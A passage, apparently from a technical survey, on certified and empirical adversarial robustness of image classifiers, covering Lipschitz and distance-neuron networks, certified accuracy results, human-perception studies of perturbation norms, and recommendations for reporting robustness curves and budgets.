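Orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input, preserve the ℓ2 length of every vector, so their ℓ2 constant is exactly 1. They can still mix all the inputs. For example, the matrix with rows (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) mixes two inputs without shrinking any ℓ2 change, but its ℓ∞ constant is 1.41. Dividing the matrix by 1.41 lowers that constant to 1, but the scaled matrix halves the ℓ∞ size of any change to a single input. Matrices that preserve the ℓ∞ size of every vector can only reorder the inputs and flip their signs, so they can't mix them.

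*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) shows how much this can reduce the certified radius. It considers tasks whose inputs have d entries, each 0 or 1, such as deciding whether any entry is 1. Two different inputs are always 1 apart in ℓ∞, so a nearest-neighbour classifier has a certified radius of 1/2. A linear unit with an ℓ∞ constant of 1 can do no better than average the entries. The average is 0 with no ones and 1/d with a single one, so changing every entry by 1/(2d) reaches the boundary between them.

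For this task and many similar ones, they proved that if every layer of a network obeys the ℓ∞ limit, its certified radius can't exceed 1/(2d), however many layers it has and whatever function it applies to each unit's output. For d = 3,072, that is 0.04/255. This bound doesn't apply to the networks trained with IBP, because nothing restricts the constants of their individual layers.

### Distance neurons

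Taking the largest entry solves the same task with a radius of 1/2 and never magnifies an ℓ∞ change. An ordinary layer can't compute a maximum within the limit. For two inputs, the maximum is x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and the absolute weights in x₂ − x₁ already add up to 2.

An ℓ∞-distance neuron replaces the weighted sum with

‖x − w‖∞ + b,

the largest difference between an input and its weight, plus a constant. Changing x by δ changes this by at most ‖δ‖∞, so the Lipschitz constant is 1 for any weights. With w and b at zero, the neuron outputs the largest of its nonnegative inputs. Zhang and colleagues proved that two layers of such neurons can represent any function of zeros and ones.

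SortNet generalises the neuron to use more than the largest difference. It sorts the differences |xᵢ − wᵢ| in descending order and adds them with weights 1 − ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on. Sorting is slow, so during training the network instead drops each difference with probability ρ and takes the largest one left. On average this equals the weighted sum. For example, the second largest difference is taken only when the largest is dropped and the second largest is kept, which has probability (1 − ρ)ρ. Training this way took about 14 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10.

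On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, SortNet reached 54.8% clean accuracy and 40.4% certified accuracy. The certified figure is four and a half points higher than that of the best ReLU network in the table. At 2/255, SortNet's certified accuracy was 56.9%, eight points lower than AD-CERT's. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at 8/255.

### Orthogonal layers on ImageNet

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) divides the ways to keep layers orthogonal into three groups. The first adds a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss, where I is the identity matrix, but this only brings W close to orthogonal. The second computes W from unrestricted parameters θ, for example as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which is always orthogonal. The third starts with an orthogonal matrix and updates it only by rotations.

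In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used the third method to train networks with up to 2 billion parameters. They proved that a convolution on a single channel, with pixels wrapping around at the edges, preserves all ℓ2 distances only if it shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore also replaces convolutions. It shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. For some units, it uses the absolute value instead of ReLU, because ReLU would shrink many changes to zero.

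A small constant doesn't certify a useful radius unless the lead is large, so the training loss also rewards large leads. But a large lead is not enough on its own. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary network had a lead of 10.2, yet the lead vanished within an ℓ2 distance of 0.07. On the same image, a network with a constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24.

The table compares LipNeXt's best results with those of the best earlier Lipschitz networks in the paper. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius.

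| Dataset | Certified ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best earlier certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 (0.28) | 92.7% | 68.6% | 67.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% | 54.5% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 14.2% |

At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, randomized smoothing certifies about twice as many images, but without LipNeXt's speed or certainty.

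The CIFAR-10 network also gives a fairly good ℓ∞ guarantee. Dividing its ℓ2 radius of 0.42 by √3,072 gives an ℓ∞ radius of 1.95/255. At that radius it certifies 55.8% of images, about as many as plain IBP does at 2/255. Its clean accuracy is 92.7%, compared with 69.2% for plain IBP. Its certified accuracy is nine points lower than AD-CERT's.

These guarantees depend on correct software. A common method for estimating a layer's largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe flawed software that certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks succeeded within that radius.

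### Certified and attacked accuracy compared

On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is 40.4%, which is 33 points below the highest reported accuracy under attack. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, randomized smoothing is 26 points below the highest reported accuracy under attack. LipNeXt is at least 29 points below it, because its certified accuracy is 55.8% at a radius of 0.42 and can't be higher at 0.5. The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is therefore somewhat larger in ℓ∞ at these budgets, but different budgets could change the order.

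Better verifiers would barely narrow the ℓ∞ gap for networks trained for provable robustness. Even a perfect verifier could not raise a network's certified accuracy above its accuracy under attack. AD-CERT's accuracy under AutoAttack is 36.7% at 8/255, less than one percentage point above its certified accuracy, and 68.4% at 2/255, about three points above.

At 8/255, most of the gap between AD-CERT's certified accuracy and the record accuracy under AutoAttack is between small networks and large ones. AD-CERT's adversarially trained teacher has the same seven layers as the certified network and scores 42.0% under AutoAttack, only six points above the certified accuracy. The record network, trained on hundreds of millions of generated images, scores 32 points higher than the teacher. Nobody has shown that certified training in ℓ∞ would gain as much from the same scale.

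Scale has helped in ℓ2, where adding generated images raised the certified accuracy of a 256-million-parameter LipNeXt from 43.3% to 54.9% at a radius of 0.42. Doubling the network's size then added less than one percentage point at the same radius. Certified ℓ2 networks are already this large, so size explains less of the remaining gap in ℓ2 than in ℓ∞.

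## How should robustness be measured and reported?

Researchers should report robustness as a curve of accuracy against perturbation size, with a separate curve for each norm. Accuracy at a single size can mislead, because the curves of two networks can cross, so their ranking can depend on the size chosen. Even a full curve measures robustness only in the chosen norm. Neither ℓ2 nor ℓ∞ matches what people notice, and a large enough perturbation in either norm can change what an image really shows.

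### Do the norms match what people see?

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether people still recognise images that are close in norm to the originals. For each norm, they altered 100 CIFAR-10 images with two attacks on an adversarially trained network, using the same budget for both. One attack favoured changes that kept a high structural similarity index (SSIM), an older measure of how alike two images look, and the other favoured changes that lowered it. Separate groups of people then chose the best of ten labels for each image.

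| Perturbation size | Accuracy of people, unaltered images | Attack that keeps SSIM high | Attack that lowers SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞ 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

One perturbation can leave an image recognisable while another of the same size makes it unrecognisable. The study used perturbations about twelve times the usual ℓ2 test budget for CIFAR-10 and about three times the usual ℓ∞ budget, so it doesn't show that the usual budgets allow as much confusion. However, in the work on scaling, human labellers also failed to recognise some images attacked at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

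Two images can also look almost the same but be far apart in norm. In two examples that Sharif and colleagues measured, a slight rotation and shift changed the image by at least 15.8 in ℓ2 and 0.87 in ℓ∞. A budget large enough to include such changes would be useless, because an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 already lets an attacker turn every image grey.

People can notice a change without mistaking the object. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers saw photographs of faces next to perturbed copies and said which image was perturbed, or that the two were the same. They identified the perturbed copy 35% of the time for ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255 and 61% for perturbations of 8/255.

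The type of attack matters as well as the budget. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four attacks at a budget of 16/255. Participants flagged 84% of the images from one attack but about 30% of those from two others. These percentages can only be used to rank the attacks, because every image was perturbed and participants had to flag exactly half of them.

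### Perturbations that change the right answer

Robust accuracy assumes that no permitted perturbation changes the correct label. If one does, a network that keeps its original answer is wrong but still counts as robust. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such cases on MNIST. For each digit, their algorithm slightly rotates and shifts training images of other classes, picks the closest match, and changes the digit towards it as far as the budget allows. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

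At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, which is usual for MNIST, 21% of the automatic attacks and 26% of the manual ones succeeded. At 0.4, these figures rose to 37% and 88%.

They then tested a network proven to be at least 87% accurate under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.4. On 100 automatically generated examples at that budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, it matched them 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network's answer stays the same even where it should change. On the automatically generated examples that people had relabelled, an undefended network matched the human labels 51% of the time, while five robust networks matched them only 8% to 27% of the time.

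The conflict arises for any distance under which some harmless change is larger than a change that alters the class. Suppose that the smallest change that turns a given 3 into a 5 has size 0.3, while some changes of size 0.4 leave it a 3. A network robust up to 0.2 may misclassify the 3 after those harmless changes, while a network robust up to 0.4 classifies it correctly but also calls the 5 a 3. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a distance without this problem is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Under such a distance, every image would be closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, so finding the nearest of one labelled example per class would always give the right answer.

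Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, argued that ℓ∞ suits MNIST better than ℓ2. One 7 and one 9 in the dataset are 3.21 apart in ℓ2, but reducing the contrast of the 7 by changing every pixel by 0.2 moves it 5.6, even though it is still a 7. In ℓ∞ the contrast change is only 0.2, while the two digits are 0.996 apart. But this argument considers class changes only between images in the dataset. Some of the altered digits in the 2020 study, which are not in the dataset, change class within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3.

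The known examples on photographs exceed the budgets researchers normally use. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple using an ℓ2 change of 19, over six times the usual budget of 3. A small object would require a smaller change.

### Do adversarial perturbations affect people?

Adversarial perturbations do affect people, but much less than they affect networks. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by random patterns. Each person chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations had an ℓ∞ size of 32/255 and pushed ten networks towards the wrong class. As a control, the researchers added the same perturbations upside down. Flipping a perturbation doesn't change its norm, but the flipped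 version has almost no effect on networks.

People made more mistakes when the perturbations were upright. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points in what appear to be the same data. With unlimited time, people generally recognised the original class.

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested smaller perturbations, from 2/255 to 16/255, with no time limit. The images were 256 by 256 pixels, and each of three experiments had about 390 participants. In one experiment, people saw two copies of a photograph of, for example, an omelette. One copy was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards a different class, and people were asked which looked more like a cat.

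At a budget of 2/255, people gave the answer that matched the perturbation 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. A network not used to make the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. Averaged over all four budgets, people were 5 to 7 percentage points above chance.

Forcing people to choose between two images makes a weak influence measurable. When people classified single images, they made relatively few errors even with perturbations of 16/255. An earlier study, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and networks on adversarial images fell to near chance after controlling for details such as the choice of images and answers. The paired design avoids some of the problems with those choices, because people judged the same two images differently depending on which class the researchers asked about.

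### Distances computed by a network

Some researchers replace the pixel norm with a distance meant to imitate human vision. The most common is learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), which compares the activations that two images produce in a network. At each position in each layer, it scales the activations to an ℓ2 length of 1, then divides them by the square root of the number of positions in the layer. LPIPS is the ℓ2 distance between the two resulting lists of numbers. The original version also weights the activations to fit human judgements.

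Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used an unweighted LPIPS distance to limit perturbations in both attacks and adversarial training. In their study of seven types of perturbation, this distance correlated well with how noticeable people found the changes. They tested networks on a 100-class version of ImageNet against five attacks: ℓ2, ℓ∞, small spatial distortions, recolouring and changes to JPEG compression. They counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five.

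| Training | Accuracy against all five attacks |
|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.5% |
| ℓ2 | 12.3% |
| LPIPS | 32.5% |

The LPIPS-trained network had not been trained on any of the five. But an attack designed for the LPIPS budget reduced the most robust network in the study to 2.4% accuracy.

LPIPS is itself a neural network, so an attacker may be able to fool it as well as the classifier. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) and *R-LPIPS* (2023) both address this problem. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) introduces a perceptual distance with a proof of robustness, but the proof covers perturbations within an ℓ2 ball, so it still depends on a pixel norm. Robustness scores also depend on which network computes the distance. Laidlaw and colleagues sometimes computed it with the classifier under attack, in which case two classifiers with the same budget face different sets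 of permitted images.

LPIPS is still useful for describing perturbations that an attack has already made. In *RAID* (2025), a dataset of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated images, the average LPIPS distance rises from 0.09 at ℓ∞ 8/255 to 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) limited how much an ℓ1 attack could change any single value, which lowered the median LPIPS distance by 68% for one attack on ImageNet. Both papers treat a lower LPIPS distance as less measured distortion, not as proof that people can't see the change.

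### One budget or the whole curve

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed plotting the share of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, or that an attacker can make it get wrong, against the budget ε. Subtracting this share from 1 gives robust accuracy as a function of ε. The other common scores summarise the same curve:

- Robust accuracy at one budget is the height of the curve at that point.
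- The median smallest perturbation is the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%, if misclassified images count as zero.
- The average smallest perturbation is the area under the curve.

Suppose classifier C gets 90 of 100 images right, and the smallest perturbation that fools it has an ℓ2 norm of 0.6 for each of the 90. Classifier D gets 80 right, and the smallest perturbation that fools it has an ℓ2 norm of 0.3 for 40 of them and 2 for the other 40.

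| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 1 | Median smallest perturbation | Average smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 90% | 90% | 0% | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| D | 80% | 40% | 40% | 0.3 | 0.92 |

The curves cross at 0.6. C has the better median and does better at a budget of 0.5, while D has the better average and does better at a budget of 1. Someone who saw only one of these scores would not know that the other classifier could be preferable.

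Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert found the same reversal in published CIFAR-10 networks (*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, 2020). The table shows the networks' robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, converted from the paper's error rates.

| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Certified | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Adversarial, with a reward for large margins | 58% | 37% | 16% |
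| Reward for large margins in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best of the four at a budget of 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. Of 22 robustness papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported results at only one budget. Adding a few more budgets doesn't fully solve the problem, because Risse and colleagues proved that for any two lists with no budgets in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier is better at every budget on the first list and the other is better at every budget on the second.

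A curve in one norm can't replace a curve in the other. For a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches the curve horizontally, but the stretching factor differs between classifiers, which is why the two compared earlier swapped places. If the decision boundary is curved, the curve's shape can change too. Göpfert and colleagues constructed points that all lie at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from a parabola but at different ℓ∞ distances. Robust accuracy then falls from 100% to 0% at a single budget in ℓ2 but in several steps in ℓ∞.

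The main drawback of curves is the computation they require, either to run a strong attack at many budgets or to search well for the smallest adversarial perturbation of each image. Weak attacks also make the whole curve too high, so it helps to plot certified accuracy on the same axes as a lower bound on the true curve.

Union accuracy is the right score when the attacker can choose the norm, but it depends on the budget chosen for each norm and doesn't show which attack caused the failures. Reports on multi-norm training should therefore also give the accuracy in each norm.

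### Average certified radius

Papers on randomized smoothing often compare methods by average certified radius, counting misclassified images as zero. This average equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) showed that the metric gives heavy weight to progress on images that are already easy.

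An image's certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p), rises steeply as the top class's vote share p approaches 1. With σ = 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3 to 3.1. This adds about as much to the average certified radius as raising the correct class's share from 0 to 0.76 on a misclassified image, although only the second change corrects an error.

A useless classifier can therefore score well. Suppose two classes are equally common and a classifier always predicts the first. It is right on half the images, with p = 1. With 100,000 noisy copies per image and σ = 1, each of those images gets the maximum radius of 3.8, so the average over all images is 1.9. A classifier that gets every image right with p = 0.9 averages only about 1.28. The ranking also depends on the number of copies. With 100 per image, the second classifier is narrowly ahead, 0.756 to 0.750.

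Sun and colleagues then designed a training method to exploit this weakness. It discards hard images partway through training, shows the network easy images more often, and searches for noise that still fools the network on those easy images. It had the highest average certified radius on CIFAR-10 of the methods they compared. The table gives results at σ = 0.5, where CAT-RS was the best earlier method.

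| Training | Average certified radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, ℓ2 0.25 | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ2 1.0 | ℓ2 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

Plain noise training is best up to a radius of 0.25 and worst from 0.5 onwards, another change in ranking that the average doesn't show. The gains at large radii are real, and Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress. Their experiments also show that ignoring hard images doesn't always reduce accuracy. At σ = 0.25, discarding them without the other two changes barely changed clean accuracy and raised certified accuracy at radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

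They recommend reporting, for each radius, the best certified accuracy across all noise levels. If the number of samples varies, they suggest publishing the distribution of p so that readers can calculate the radii for any number of samples.

### Image size and the two norms

Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of pixel values. Changing every value by a given amount then produces a perturbation with twice the ℓ2 norm but the same ℓ∞ norm. The table shows this for colour images with pixel values from 0 to 1.

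| Image size | Input dimension d | ℓ2 length of a 2/255 change to every value | Largest even change within ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 | 3,072 | 0.43 | 2.30/255 |
| 64 by 64 | 12,288 | 0.87 | 1.15/255 |
| 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 3.04 | 0.33/255 |

An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is a much weaker test on large photographs than on CIFAR-10. The root-mean-square change, by contrast, doesn't depend on image size if the perturbation changes the same share of the picture by the same amount.

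Distances between images of different classes also grow with resolution in ℓ2. Risse and colleagues measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of another class. In ℓ2, this distance ranged from 3.6 to 18.6 on CIFAR-10 and from 5.2 to 47.5 on Tiny ImageNet, whose images are 64 by 64. In ℓ∞, the ranges were almost identical, at 0.27 to 0.70 and 0.27 to 0.71. Tiny ImageNet also has more classes, and the study used more of its images, so resolution is not the only difference between the two measurements.

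An ℓ∞ budget that is reasonable for one dataset can make robustness impossible on another. In a set of German traffic signs, the two closest images from different classes were 0.07 apart in ℓ∞. At any budget above 0.035, an attacker can turn both into the same image, so no classifier can be robust on both. On MNIST, the smallest such distance was 0.88.

### What a report should state

To be usable, a robustness result needs the norm, the perturbation budget, the pixel scale, the input dimension, and the attack or proof behind it. For example, the leading ℓ∞ network on RobustBench classifies 73.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255, with d = 3,072 and pixel values from 0 to 1. The budget is ambiguous without the pixel scale, because a perturbation of 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale has size 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 and 16/255 on a scale from −1 to 1. Readers also need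 the input dimension to compare ℓ2 budgets across datasets. Results from randomized smoothing should also include the noise level, the number of samples, and the probability of error.

Claims that a perturbation is invisible need separate evidence. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compares its 8/255 perturbations with ordinary edits. The perturbations had an average LPIPS distance of 0.067, compared with 0.006 for saving the image as a high-quality JPEG and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. The paper describes the perturbations as small but doesn't call them invisible, because some can be seen on close inspection.

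### Which norm fits which threat?

ℓ∞ fits a limit on each value separately, such as rounding error in an image file or a known tolerance for each reading of a sensor. ℓ2 fits a limit on total energy, which is proportional to the squared ℓ2 length, such as the power of an interfering signal added to a recording. An attacker who can edit an image file freely and only has to avoid attention may spread a faint change over the whole image or make a stronger one in a small area. In that case, a defender should test both norms, and preferably other changes as well.

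Neither norm is suitable for many real attacks, such as the small rotations, stickers, fake eyeglasses and 3D-printed objects listed in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019). Outside images, the main requirement is often that the altered input still works. For instance, the PDF attack of 2013 could only add keywords. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) restricts altered network traffic to feature values already observed for a given class.

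### Should researchers keep the standard budgets?

Standard budgets make results comparable and let others check them. Checks such as Croce and Hein's retest of published defences need a threat model that anyone can reproduce exactly, which is easy with a norm but difficult with a panel of human judges. Most methods for proving robustness also need a norm. Göpfert and colleagues note that changes with a small norm are frequently imperceptible, so a network that fails on them fails on changes that people would ignore, though passing the test doesn't show that it sees as people do.

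The case against testing at a fixed perturbation budget is that researchers may optimise for that budget instead of for robustness. Risse and colleagues examined two networks trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, one on MNIST and one on a similar dataset of clothing images, and found that both robustness curves changed slope at about 0.1. They suggest that training may have moved the decision boundaries just beyond the tested distance. Raising the budget is not a safe remedy, because making a network robust to larger perturbations can make it ignore changes that alter an image's true class. On MNIST, networks adversarially trained at larger ℓ∞ budgets agreed less often with people about the digits that Tramèr and colleagues had altered.

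The objection is strongest for MNIST, where the usual ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 is already large enough to change the true class of some digits. It is weaker for ImageNet at 4/255, where the best networks still fail on about 40% of images and the known changes of true class need much larger perturbations. Reporting a full curve with the standard budgets marked would keep results comparable and show whether a network's robustness drops sharply just beyond those budgets.
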